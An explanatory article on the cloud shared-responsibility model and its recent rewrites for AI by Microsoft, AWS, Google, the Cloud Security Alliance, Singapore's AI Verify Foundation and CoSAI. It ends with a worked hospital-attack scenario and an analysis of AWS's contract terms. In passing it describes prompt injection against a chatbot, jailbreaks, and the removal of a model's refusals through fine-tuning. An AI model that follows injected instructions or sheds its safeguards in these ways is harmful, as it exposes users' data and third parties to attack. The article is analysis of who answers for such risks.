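# The cloud shared-responsibility model and AI model development

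## What is the shared-responsibility model in cloud computing?

The shared-responsibility model divides the work of security between a cloud provider, which rents out computers, storage or software over a network, and its customers. Broadly, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures whatever it runs there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each publish a version of the model, and US government agencies repeat it in their own guidance. AI developers often rent the machines on which they build AI models, so this division now bears on who is responsible for an AI model that turns out to be dangerous.

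When organisations owned their machines, there was little question about who was responsible for securing them. A bank with its own server room controlled everything from the door lock to the application. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a provider that pools its machines to serve many customers and reassigns capacity as demand changes. A customer generally does not know exactly where its programs are running. The customer cannot inspect the building, and the provider does not choose the customer's programs or passwords, so neither can secure the whole system alone.

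### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

The best-known wording of the division comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware, software, networking and buildings that run its services, and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud.

The exact boundary depends on how a provider rents out a machine. A physical server in a data centre runs a host operating system and virtualization software, which lets one server behave like several separate computers, called virtual machines. The customer rents a virtual machine and runs a guest operating system and applications on it. AWS is responsible for everything from the host operating system and virtualization software down to the physical security of the site. The customer is responsible for the guest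 operating system, the applications, and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies with the machine. If the customer sets the firewall to admit all traffic, that mistake is the customer's responsibility, even if the firewall works as AWS built it.

Auditors use the word "control" for any measure that protects a system. *Shared responsibility*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, divides controls into inherited, shared and customer-specific. Customers inherit physical and environmental controls, such as building security, fire suppression and power, which AWS handles entirely. Customer-specific controls depend entirely on the application. For instance, a customer may have to keep certain data within a particular security zone, and only the customer knows which data.

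In AWS's scheme, AWS and the customer each perform their own version of a shared task on their own layer. The label "shared" is a little misleading because it suggests that they work on one task together. Each trains its own employees, for example. Each also handles its own patching, which means installing corrections that close flaws in software. AWS patches the infrastructure, and the customer patches its guest operating system and applications. If the same flaw is in both the host and the guest, AWS fixes only the host's copy, and the customer stays exposed until it fixes the guest's.

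### How the line moves with the service

How much the customer is responsible for depends on what it rents. The industry sorts cloud services into three types, and the standard definitions, by Mell and Grance, distinguish them by what the customer can control.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) gives the customer basic computing resources, such as virtual machines and storage, on which it can run any software, including its choice of operating system. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer brings an application and the provider supplies the environment in which it runs. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based email, and controls little beyond some settings. Google Cloud's examples of the three are Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines; App Engine, which runs customers' own applications; and Google Workspace, which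 provides office software.

The division of responsibility depends on the type of cloud service. With IaaS, for example, the customer updates the guest operating system. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2011) say in *NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* that the customer should assume full responsibility for the guest operating system, while the provider controls the host. With PaaS, the customer no longer sees the operating system and the provider maintains it, but the customer still maintains its own application. With SaaS, the provider maintains the application too. The US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) assigns operating system updates in the same way across the three types.

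Providers often set out such divisions in a responsibility matrix, a table that assigns each task to the provider, the customer or both. A simplified one, built from the accounts of Liu and colleagues and the NSA, looks like this:

| Task | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and the hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the host operating system | Provider | Provider | Provider |
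| Update the guest operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Maintain the application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Decide who may reach the data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer is always responsible for the bottom row. Even a customer that rents finished software still chooses who gets an account and what data to put in the software, and no provider can protect that customer from a badly chosen password.

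Actual products do not always fit neatly into the table's three types. In its managed services, AWS runs a database or similar component for the customer, and the customer's role in patching depends on whether customers share the underlying system. For Amazon S3, a storage service on which many customers share one system, AWS applies patches without any action by the customer. For Amazon RDS, a database service that gives each customer a separate system, AWS finds the vulnerability, develops and tests the patch, releases it and notifies the customer. The customer then has to choose a maintenance window, apply the update or schedule a restart. A customer that ignores the notice may be running a database with a known vulnerability.

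AWS (2016) described this differently in its security white paper of June 2016. AWS listed RDS among the services for which it would patch both the guest operating system and the database, and told customers that they need not worry about patching them. The practice may have changed since, or the description may only have become more exact, but a customer that relied on the older text would now misjudge its own duties. The NSA warns that specific services, especially SaaS products, may depart from the general scheme, and advises organisations to check the details of every service they use.

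### Duty follows control

Most of these assignments follow from the principle that whoever controls a component must secure it. Liu and colleagues derive the shared-responsibility model directly from this principle. Under traditional arrangements, one organisation controls the whole stack of computing resources. In the cloud, two parties control different parts of the stack, so responsibility for securing it is split between them.

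The large providers used the same reasoning in their early papers. AWS (2015) took responsibility for the underlying infrastructure and left customers to secure the workloads they deploy. It presented this as an advantage because customers could choose the level of protection that suited their data. A year later, AWS stated explicitly that because customers keep control over their data, they also keep the responsibilities that go with it. These include choosing what to store, in which country, whether to encrypt it and who may see it.

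Microsoft took a similar approach. In April 2016, it announced a paper to show potential customers of Azure, its cloud business, which security duties were Microsoft's and which were theirs (Microsoft, 2016). The paper's second version, *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (Simorjay, 2017), cited the NIST architecture and divided security into seven responsibilities. The customer is always responsible for classifying data, since only the customer knows what is sensitive, and the provider is always responsible for physical security. The parties' shares of the other five vary with the service. These are the protection of users' devices, identity and access, applications, networks, and host infrastructure. Even a single feature can require work from both parties. For multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, Microsoft must make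 the feature work and the customer must configure it. Microsoft still describes responsibility in terms of control, telling customers that they must protect "the cloud components you control".

Assigning responsibility by control makes sense because a party cannot repair a component it cannot reach. But control is a cruder test than it seems, because one party may control a setting while the other shaped the choice. Simorjay notes that an Azure web service was open to public view by default, and that a customer who wanted something else had to change the configuration. Under the control test, an accidental exposure is the customer's failure, even though Microsoft picked the default and could have picked a closed one for all its customers at once. Liu and colleagues propose a somewhat different test, which assigns each security control to the party in the better position to implement it. The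 two tests give the same answer for most tasks but may differ for defaults, and the providers' papers generally refer to control.

There is also some evidence that customers misunderstand this division. According to the NSA, they often assume that the provider is responsible for more of their data's protection than it is, and so fail to take steps that only they can take. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions automatically, without anyone at the provider checking them for mistakes, and the NSA adds that providers are not responsible for detecting when an attacker exploits a customer's mistake. Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, but it gives no figure, and the industry report it cites lists misconfiguration only third. Providers also have some interest in blaming breaches on customers' settings. Google does concede, however, that the model "stops short"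 of helping customers achieve better security, and it offers a more involved approach that it calls shared fate.

It is harder to check that each party is meeting its responsibilities than to divide those responsibilities between them. The NSA observes that customers usually cannot test the security of the provider's infrastructure themselves and have to rely on third-party assessments. AWS told its customers in 2016 that they could not visit its data centres, so it gave them auditors' reports instead. Many providers also promise to enter a customer's systems only in specific circumstances, often with the customer's consent. Each party therefore has to trust the other to do much of its part. Google acknowledges that it is not easy to define which party should do what when an incident occurs, and that many investigations require the two to work closely together.

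### Whom the doctrine protects, and what binds the parties

The shared-responsibility model was developed to protect the customer's own data and systems. In its 2016 paper, AWS described its aim as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its customers' systems and data. These classic goals of information security mean that outsiders should not read the data, nobody should tamper with it, and its owner should be able to get it when needed. Liu and colleagues adopt a similar definition from US federal law, in which security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from unauthorized reading, use, alteration, disruption or destruction.

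Because that definition concerns unauthorized access, it leaves out harm that customers do to others through authorized use of their own systems. Suppose a customer patches its machines promptly, encrypts its files, restricts access to a handful of employees, and uses the system to write software that attacks hospitals. No one has gained unauthorized access to anything of the customer's, and both the customer and the provider have met their duties under the shared-responsibility model, which includes no duties to the hospitals. Neither AWS nor Liu and colleagues explicitly say they mean to exclude such victims, but the exclusion follows from what they count as security.

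Some third parties benefit from the shared-responsibility model. Google points out that US rules on health information and the payment-card industry's security standard both divide duties between provider and customer, and those rules are meant to protect patients and cardholders. But they protect the data that the customer holds about these people, and do little for someone injured by the customer's product.

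The published diagrams also create few obligations by themselves. AWS's 2016 paper carries a notice that AWS's responsibilities and liabilities are controlled by its customer agreements, and that the paper is not part of those agreements and does not change them. Microsoft similarly offers Simorjay's paper "for informational purposes only" and without warranties. A customer that suffers a security breach therefore cannot rely on the diagram alone to make a claim against the provider. It has to look to its contract and to any duties the law imposes on either side.

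Service-level agreements, the part of the contract that specifies performance and remedies, can also list promises that the provider explicitly does not make. Liu and colleagues write that customers typically cannot negotiate these terms unless they expect to be heavy users. That exception may matter for AI, since a developer that rents thousands of chips is a heavy user.

### Where an AI model fits

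In AI development, a training run is the computation that produces a model from data. It produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model, and it costs much less than building one from scratch. A dangerous model is one that could help cause severe harm to people outside the contract between provider and customer, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

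A developer that trains an AI model on rented virtual machines is using ordinary IaaS. Because responsibility follows control, the developer must secure the guest operating system, the training program, the data and the resulting weights, while the provider secures the chips, the host software and the building. Providers have since written separate versions of the shared-responsibility model for AI services, but the original version already covers theft of the weights, because weights are valuable data and copying them without permission is unauthorized access. It does not cover the harm that could follow if the developer itself trains and releases an AI model that can help design a weapon. Such a release does not breach the security of the rented machines, so the original version makes neither party responsible for preventing that harm.

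## How has the model been rewritten for AI?

The original shared-responsibility model has no separate place for an AI model. Its matrices assign responsibility for buildings, operating systems, applications and data. An AI model resembles both of the last two, since its weights are data that behave like a program. Often a company other than the cloud provider or the customer made it. Since 2023, cloud companies, industry groups and a foundation in Singapore have published versions of the shared-responsibility model that try to include AI models. These versions mostly agree on who secures the machines but agree much less on who is responsible for what the AI model does, and few mention people outside the contract.

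### Service types and layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published an early version of the model for AI on its website in July 2023. *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023) kept the original model's three service types and applied them to generative AI. The two parties are the AI service provider, usually a cloud company, and the AI service user, a company that builds an application with the provider's help.

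Suppose a bank rents machines and trains an existing AI model further on its own documents. In Manral's scheme, this is IaaS. The provider supplies the chips and may offer a choice of ready-made models. The bank must check where its model came from, check the origin and security of the training data, run the finished model, filter the prompts people type into it, and deal with copyright. With PaaS, the provider hosts a trained model, so it secures the model and its training data, and the bank secures the application it builds on top. With SaaS, the bank doesn't work with the model directly, and the provider is responsible for it.

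Two of Manral's assignments look odd compared with the original shared-responsibility model. He makes the IaaS customer responsible for physical infrastructure security, although the provider owns the chips and the customer cannot enter the building. He also leaves application security with the SaaS customer, who normally controls little beyond settings. Manral offered the proposal as early terminology and asked for comments, so these may be slips. He wanted both parties to build quickly without waiting for each other, and he covered only what each does for the application. He assigned nobody to test what a model can do before its release, and he did not mention people outside the contract.

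Microsoft had its own version by 2024, which also kept the three service types but divided the work by the layers of an AI system. When an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a customer's complaints, the employee and their device belong to the usage layer. The application layer fetches the complaints and sends them with the request to the AI model in the platform layer, which generates the summary. The platform layer also includes the model's weights and training data, and the infrastructure that runs the model.

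At the platform layer, someone must build a safety system that filters harmful instructions going into the model and harmful content coming out. Microsoft's examples are hate and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). The application layer needs another system to inspect the material sent to the model and the model's interactions with outside tools. At the usage layer, the work is mostly familiar (access rights, secure devices, data protection), but Microsoft adds that organisations should update their acceptable-use rules and teach staff about convincing fake voices and videos.

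The platform filter goes beyond the original shared-responsibility model. Microsoft treats preventing hateful answers as part of the shared work, even though such answers involve no unauthorized access to anyone's data. It generally assigns each duty to whoever performs the task, so the customer's share depends on the service. Microsoft has built safety systems into its PaaS and SaaS products but names none built into the machines it rents out. Customers who run their own AI models on those machines can add Microsoft's separate content-filtering service or build something else.

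Microsoft mainly advises customers to avoid this position by starting with finished products such as its Copilot assistants, moving to PaaS only if those do not suit, and building custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethics of AI. This advice is sensible, and it also steers customers towards the products on which Microsoft does most of the work. A filter cannot replace testing, because it stops harmful requests only while the model runs behind it, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. A developer can test the model for dangerous abilities to find out whether the weights are safe to release at all.

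### Singapore's step from security to safety

In 2024, Singapore proposed extending the shared-responsibility model beyond security. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* covers nine subjects, starting with accountability. Under the framework, companies that develop AI models, companies that deploy applications, and cloud providers should all answer to end-users. It separately addresses how to divide responsibilities in advance and how people can get redress if something still goes wrong.

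The Foundation looked to the cloud industry for a way to divide responsibility in advance. AI products, like cloud products, depend on several companies that each control one part, and the cloud industry had already worked out which company should do what. The Foundation therefore saw value in extending this approach to AI development, with each company's duties based on its level of control. It said cloud providers had made a good start with security controls and proposed a similar approach for "other safety concerns". Its chapter on accountability does not list those concerns, but the phrase allows the doctrine to cover harms that involve no break-in, which the original version leaves out.

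Control over an AI model depends on how its developer releases it. If the developer keeps the model closed, application companies can use it only as a service. If it publishes the weights, they can download and alter the model, and if it also publishes the code and training data, they can retrain it from scratch. The Foundation suggests that companies using such open models should have to download them from reputable platforms, to reduce the risk that someone has tampered with them. A strict reading of the control test would reduce a developer's duties once it publishes its weights, because it gives up control over what happens to them, even though the model is then hardest to recall.

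The Foundation did not publish a responsibility matrix. It thought model developers were well placed to lead the work because they know the most about their models, and it said the details would have to be worked out gradually. The developers' knowledge is a strong reason for them to lead, but they also gain the most from defining their own duties narrowly, much as cloud providers did when they drew their own diagrams.

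The Foundation acknowledges that no allocation of responsibility can account for everything, so its framework includes proposals for redress. It discusses several safety nets, including indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to cover certain risks for their customers, such as third-party copyright claims over the use of their AI products. The Foundation reads this as an implicit admission that developers are responsible for their training data and for how their models are used.

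Other harms are less clear, and some may affect society as a whole and appear only once AI is in use. For these, the Foundation suggests updating the law to give people harmed by AI protections like those that buyers of physical products already have. It points to two European Union directives, both unfinished at the time, that were meant to make damage easier to prove. For any remaining harms, it says no-fault insurance deserves further study. This kind of insurance, which includes some American motor insurance, pays the injured party's costs without first deciding who was to blame.

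These nets suit some harms better than others. A copyright owner can identify the product, name a defendant and claim a sum of money. A hospital attacked with the help of an AI model may never learn which model the attacker used, and it is not one of the end-users the Foundation wants companies to answer to. With no-fault insurance, the hospital would not have to prove fault, but the framework leaves open who would pay the premiums and how an insurer would price a rare and possibly enormous loss.

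### What AWS and Google tell customers who train

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI projects into five scopes by how much of the AI model the customer owns. In Scope 1, an employee uses a public chatbot. In Scope 2, the organisation buys business software with AI features. In Scope 3, it builds its own application on another company's model, and in Scope 4, it fine-tunes such a model with its own data. In Scope 5, it trains a model from scratch and, in AWS's words, owns "every aspect of the model."

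The advice grows more demanding with each scope. An organisation in Scope 1 should enter only public, non-proprietary data because the service may learn from what people type. In Scope 2, it should secure contractual protections and the right to opt out of such learning. From Scope 3 onwards, it should study how an attacker might manipulate the model. AWS emphasises prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model follow the attacker's wishes instead of its operator's.

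Organisations in Scopes 4 and 5 also face the problem that a trained model has no internal access control. A database administrator can restrict a row to certain employees, but anyone who can query a model may be able to extract anything it has learned. AWS therefore advises customers to classify the whole model at the level of the most sensitive data used in its training. If someone later demands that their data be deleted, the only fully effective remedy is to remove it from the training set and retrain the model. In Scope 5, the customer also becomes a provider, and its lawyers must write the terms on which other people may use the model.

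The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project discussed below, remarked in May 2026 that AWS had no published shared-responsibility model for AI. The coalition lists an Amazon employee among its reviewers, so Amazon had some opportunity to object. The AWS scoping matrix covers only the customer's side, though it resembles a shared-responsibility model. It sorts the customer's projects and lists what the customer should consider in each, but it doesn't list any duties for AWS. Scope 5 would apply equally to a company that trained its model on its own machines. To find out what AWS must do for a training run, a customer has to consult the general cloud model.

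AWS asks customers in Scopes 3 to 5 to consider "AI safety" as well as data security when they study threats, but its explanation concentrates on prompt injection and leaked data. It does not ask a customer who trains a model from scratch to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility*, last updated in September 2025, divides responsibility between Google and the customer on its platform for building, training and deploying AI models. Google protects the data centres and networks, controls access to the platform, watches for and responds to security incidents, and complies with data-protection law. The customer controls access to its own data and services, secures its applications, and watches them for incidents.

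Software updates work much as they do for AWS's managed databases. Google releases patched versions of its ready-made software for training and running models, and the customer is responsible for using them.

The page expressly covers training, but it does not require anyone to test the resulting model or limit what it can do. The closest requirement is that customers obey the laws that apply to their use, on the ground that they are the experts in their own business. This protects outsiders only if the law already forbids the harmful act, and Google does not commit to checking compliance.

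### A catalogue with five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance returned to the subject with *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, which set out the components of an AI shared-responsibility model and covered data protection, model security and vulnerability repair. In July 2025, it published the much larger *AI Controls Matrix*, a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives, each stating what a protective measure should achieve.

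The matrix replaces the customer and provider in Manral's proposal with five roles. A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure. A model provider develops and trains AI models, and an orchestrated service provider runs the platforms that connect models to a business. An application provider builds the product, and the AI customer uses it. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* describes an ownership column in which some controls belong to the model provider, some to the AI customer, and some to several parties together. One company may hold several roles. For example, a developer that trains a model on rented chips is a customer of the cloud provider and a model provider to everyone who uses the model.

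*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) lists nine categories of threat that the matrix addresses, including model theft, poisoned training data, leaked data and service failures. All nine concern problems for an AI service, its owner or the people whose data it holds, and none covers someone using a service that works as intended to injure a third party.

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance issued separate guidance for each role under version 1.1 of the matrix, and its detailed instructions go further than this list suggests. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a cloud provider regularly conducts red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests should cover harmful or malicious outputs, and outputs that lead other AI systems to take unsafe actions.

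This is the most direct duty over a model's behaviour that any of these versions gives a cloud provider, but it is hard to apply to a company that only rents out machines. Such a company does not normally see what its customers' models produce, and the Alliance defines the cloud provider as the supplier of the underlying infrastructure. The duty makes more sense for a provider that also runs AI models as a service.

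The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) sets out the developer's own duties. A model provider should arrange an independent assessment at least once a year, with adversarial testing "where applicable". It should prioritize fixes for any problems found by considering, among other things, the safety of the model's outputs and its potential for misuse. A finding that a model could help with a cyberattack would presumably rank high. But prioritizing a repair is a weaker requirement than withholding the model from release until the repair is done.

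*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports that the new version of the matrix has 247 control objectives, 13 of them in a section on model security that includes the protection of weights. Organisations can assess themselves with a 320-item questionnaire or seek an outside audit, so the matrix offers a way to check whether a party has done its share.

Bregkou also compares the matrix with the European Union's AI Act and finds that 85 of the 247 objectives have no counterpart there, which she attributes to the Act not addressing infrastructure security. The comparison does not identify requirements in the Act that the matrix lacks, so a company cannot infer from it that following the matrix satisfies the Act.

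### CoSAI's rule of one accountable party

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most elaborate attempt to set out who is responsible for what. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards organisation OASIS. CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May 2026, and CoSAI's announcement (2026) credits contributions from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others. CoSAI wants to end a familiar dispute in which, when an AI system fails, the model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

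CoSAI took the earlier versions by Microsoft and Manral as its starting point, counted three layers in them, and expanded these to five:

- **AI Business and Usage** covers the decision to use AI, the rules for staff, and compliance with the regulations of a particular industry, such as medicine or banking.
- **AI Information** covers who owns the data, who may see it, and which data employees put into outside AI tools without permission.
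- **AI Application** covers the product built around the AI model, including its checks on what users type and its links to other software.
- **AI Platform** covers the machines and services that host and run models.
- **AI Model Provider** covers the making of the model, from the source of its training data to the disclosure of flaws found later.

The central principle is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". CoSAI uses the terms of a common management chart, in which the responsible party does the work and the accountable party must answer for it. Several parties may therefore work on a task, but only one answers for the outcome.

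CoSAI illustrates this with a prompt injection that makes a company's chatbot reveal personal data. The model's developer is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for isolating its tenants' systems from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer should have checked the inputs and kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The company that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach. The rule treats the incident as four separate failures, so each party knows what it has to repair, but it gives no way to divide the loss among them.

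The framework follows its own rule of naming one accountable party per task in its detailed tables, which cover 17 tasks such as content filtering, fine-tuning and running the computers. It does not follow the rule in its summary matrix, which readers are more likely to copy. The matrix has a column for each type of service and, within each layer, one line for the customer and one for the provider. In the IaaS column, all five layers are labeled "customer-owned" on the customer's line and "provider-managed" on the provider's.

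These labels contradict each other under CoSAI's own definitions. "Customer-owned" means the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. "Provider-managed" means the provider owns and operates the layer and the customer inherits its controls. The provider's line reads "provider-managed" for every layer under every type of service, 20 cases in all, so it does not distinguish the services. In seven of those cases, the customer's line reads "customer-owned".

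CoSAI probably meant that two parties could each be accountable for different activities within a layer. Its appendix on IaaS supports this reading. At the platform layer, it assigns the computers, storage and networks to the provider, and the operating system, the software that runs the model, the safety limits and the monitoring to the customer. This is the ordinary cloud division. But the reading conflicts with CoSAI's definitions, which refer to full accountability for the layer. Another appendix, on the evidence that each party should keep, also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

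The conflict affects fine-tuning in practice. CoSAI's table of platform tasks makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it, but its description of IaaS makes the customer fully accountable for the model's behaviour. If a company downloads a published model, fine-tunes it on rented machines and makes it dangerous, the table makes the original developer accountable, while the IaaS description makes the company accountable. CoSAI also counts anyone who significantly modifies a model for distribution as a model provider. That would settle the question if the company distributed its version, but not if it kept the model for its own use.

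A developer that trains its own model from scratch on rented machines is both the customer and the model provider. CoSAI gives it complete responsibility for the model's safety and security and requires it to build all the safety limits and monitoring itself. The cloud provider supplies the infrastructure and keeps tenants separate.

CoSAI also expects model providers to attack their own models in tests and to document thoroughly what the models can and cannot do. An honest developer that did this would probably discover some dangerous abilities. The framework does not list these among the things to look for, because CoSAI limits its scope to securing AI systems against unauthorized access, tampering or misuse. It considers "safety" important but outside that scope, and it also excludes the generation of malware and phishing messages. The framework thus makes the IaaS customer responsible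 for a model's safety without setting out what safety requires.

The framework's real cases have the same focus. Air Canada had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares, and a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for one dollar. In both cases the loss fell on the company that deployed the chatbot or on its customer, rather than on an unrelated third party.

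CoSAI also states that the framework does not define consequences for a party that fails in its duties. It leaves enforcement, liability and repair to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policies, and advises organisations to put remedies into their supplier agreements. Naming an accountable party still helps a court or regulator see whom the industry expected to act, but it does not by itself give an injured person a legal claim.

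### Versions for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks through other software, sometimes without asking a person before each step. The control test is harder to apply to agents because the user who starts one may not choose what it does next. CoSAI therefore grades agents on six levels, from tools that only supply information to systems that make decisions across several fields for people to review afterwards.

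Accountability depends on the agent's level of autonomy. When a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable. When the agent carries out plans that a person only approves or supervises, the application developer is accountable. At the two highest levels, the developer shares accountability with the agent platform's supplier, although CoSAI's principle calls for one accountable party. The organisation that uses the agent still sets limits on what the agent may do. CoSAI wants people to be able to intervene immediately with every autonomous agent, and for the most autonomous ones it requires tests of the emergency stop every month or after each new deployment.

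CoSAI says in its introduction to these levels that accountability also shifts towards platform operators, but its guidance for each level gives them no additional share. Elsewhere, the framework gives cloud providers familiar tasks, such as isolating agents from one another and letting customers decide how long to keep logs.

The Cloud Security Alliance has addressed AI agents by including in version 1.1 of its matrix a mapping to AIUC-1, a certification for the security, safety and reliability of agents. Bregkou finds 104 objectives in the matrix that AIUC-1 does not cover, and explains that 97 of them, including physical security and business continuity, are left to older security standards by design.

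### The versions compared

In the table below, "silent" means that the version gives the task to nobody.

| Version | Securing the machines | Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Preventing harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manral | Provider supplies them, but the text makes the IaaS customer secure them | Silent | Silent |
| Microsoft | Whoever runs the platform layer | Silent | Whoever runs the platform layer filters harmful inputs and outputs |
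| AI Verify Foundation | Follows control, as in existing cloud models | Encourages third-party testing in general | No fixed assignment; suggests insurance and updated law |
| AWS | Silent; AWS's general cloud model applies | Customer considers "AI safety" threats; silent on dangerous abilities | Silent |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix | Cloud provider | Model provider arranges adversarial testing where applicable | Cloud provider tests for harmful outputs |
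| Google Cloud | Google | Silent | Silent, except that the customer must obey the law |
| CoSAI | Cloud provider | Model provider tests the model and documents its abilities; silent on dangerous ones | Outside CoSAI's scope |

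## Who answers for a model that a customer trains on rented machines?

Suppose a small developer rents 1,024 Nvidia H100 AI chips from a cloud provider for 30 days, trains a language model from scratch, and publishes the weights for anyone to download. A few months later, a criminal gang runs the model on its own computers and uses it to break into a hospital's network. Under the published matrices, almost everything that might have prevented the attack was the developer's job. The rental contract may also make the developer pay if the hospital sues the cloud provider, though a small company may have little money.

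### The developer's tasks

A customer who trains a model on rented machines starts by choosing the data, and CoSAI makes the customer fully accountable for it. CoSAI expects whoever makes a model to check the data's sources and licences, test for bias and keep a record of the data from its raw form to the finished model. A company that sells the customer a dataset has to check its quality and track its origin. AWS adds that organisations training their own models should avoid sensitive data such as personal information. These measures mostly protect the people who own the data or appear in it. They would not lead the customer to leave out a collection of virology papers or working attack code that was properly licensed, well documented and free of personal information.

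The developer is also responsible for testing the model, though CoSAI does not tell developers to look for dangerous abilities. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for a yearly assessment, which suits a service that stays under its owner's control. But this developer could train its model in June, publish the weights in July and schedule the first assessment for the following spring, long after anyone could withdraw them.

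No one further up the chain asks for the developer's test results either. CoSAI wants vendors to give customers evidence that they have done their work, such as security certificates from a cloud provider and adversarial test reports from a model's maker. As the developer's vendor, the cloud provider has to show the developer its certificates, but it has no corresponding reason to ask how the developer's model performed.

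A small developer may be unable to run the most important tests. Amazon works with specialised firms and academics to test its own most capable models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under the control test, the developer is responsible for this work because it controls the model, even if it lacks the expertise. Liu and colleagues propose instead assigning each task to the party better placed to do it, which might give some of the testing to a provider like Amazon. This would make less difference if the provider only rents out chips and has no more expertise in biology than its customer.

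The developer is also responsible for building the model's safety limits and monitoring. If it publishes the weights, filters on its own servers will not protect copies that run elsewhere. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who download the weights can weaken those refusals with further fine-tuning.

CoSAI's tables have no separate row for the decision to release a model. The nearest entry is deployment, which CoSAI assigns, along with safety, to the customer on rented machines. Neither CoSAI nor AWS's scoping matrix sets a test result that should stop a release, so the developer decides alone. A developer that has paid for a month on a thousand chips has an obvious reason to go ahead.

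Ideally, somebody would warn other hospitals after the attack. CoSAI expects model providers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models and cloud providers to notify customers of incidents on their platforms. Neither expectation covers the hospital attack, because the model worked as its developer built it and the gang ran it on machines unconnected to the cloud provider. The developer may never hear of the attack, because it cannot see what people do with downloaded weights.

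### What the developer agrees to

CoSAI leaves liability to contracts and the law, so the rental agreement matters more in a lawsuit than any matrix. A developer that rents from AWS on standard terms is bound by the *Customer Agreement*, last updated on 1 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). It makes customers responsible for their content and for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, except what AWS causes by breaching the agreement. Customers must also ensure that neither their content nor their users' use of it breaks the law or AWS's policies.

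The training data and the weights would presumably count as the developer's content. It is less clear whether the gang's use of the weights counts against the developer, because the agreement's wording could support either reading. Under the agreement, a customer "will be deemed to have taken any action" that it permits or facilitates in relation to its content. AWS could argue that publishing the weights facilitated the break-in. The developer could answer that the gang never used AWS, and that a contract for renting computers cannot make the developer responsible for every crime committed with a file it published.

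AWS's acceptable-use policy would not clearly have forbidden the training run. The July 2021 policy bars customers from using AWS's services for illegal activity, to encourage terrorism or other serious harm, or to violate the security of any computer, and from helping others do so (AWS, 2021). It does not mention AI models. Training a general-purpose language model is not normally illegal, and the gang attacked the hospital from other machines. AWS would have a stronger case if the developer had deliberately built the model for break-ins, or if someone had launched the attack from the developer's account.

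AWS's newer policy for AI probably does not apply to a model that a customer trains on rented machines. The *AWS Responsible AI Policy* (AWS, 2025), last updated in January 2025, covers the AI and machine-learning services that AWS provides. The May 2026 *Service Terms* (AWS, 2026) list more than 30 AI services, but not EC2, the AWS service for renting virtual machines. A developer covered by the policy would have to test its application only if it used the AI for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis, hiring or lending. The policy bans using the services to harm people or get around safety filters, but it does not require anyone to find out what a newly trained model can do.

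### Who pays if the hospital sues

The hospital cannot easily sue an anonymous gang, and the developer may have little money, so the hospital's lawyers would probably consider suing AWS. Whether a court would hold AWS liable depends on the general law, but the customer agreement requires the developer to defend and indemnify AWS against third-party claims concerning the developer's use of the services, even if the developer has broken no rule. If AWS has to answer a subpoena in connection with such a claim, the developer must also reimburse AWS for its lawyers' fees and for its employees' time at AWS's hourly rates.

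AWS gives a much narrower indemnity in return. It covers claims that AWS's services infringe someone's intellectual property, which would not help the developer here. AWS otherwise provides the services "as is" and disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows.

The agreement caps each party's ordinary liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. In the example, 1,024 chips run for 720 hours, or 737,280 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the bill and therefore the cap are about $2.2 million. If a fault at AWS ruined the training run, the developer could generally recover no more than that, and could not claim for lost profits or the value of the lost weights.

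But the cap does not apply to indemnities. If the hospital won $50 million from AWS over the developer's use of the machines, the developer would owe AWS the full $50 million plus the cost of the defence. That is more than 20 times what it paid to train the model. The indemnity continues after the agreement ends, so even if the developer had closed its account, it could still owe AWS money for an attack that took place a year after the training run.

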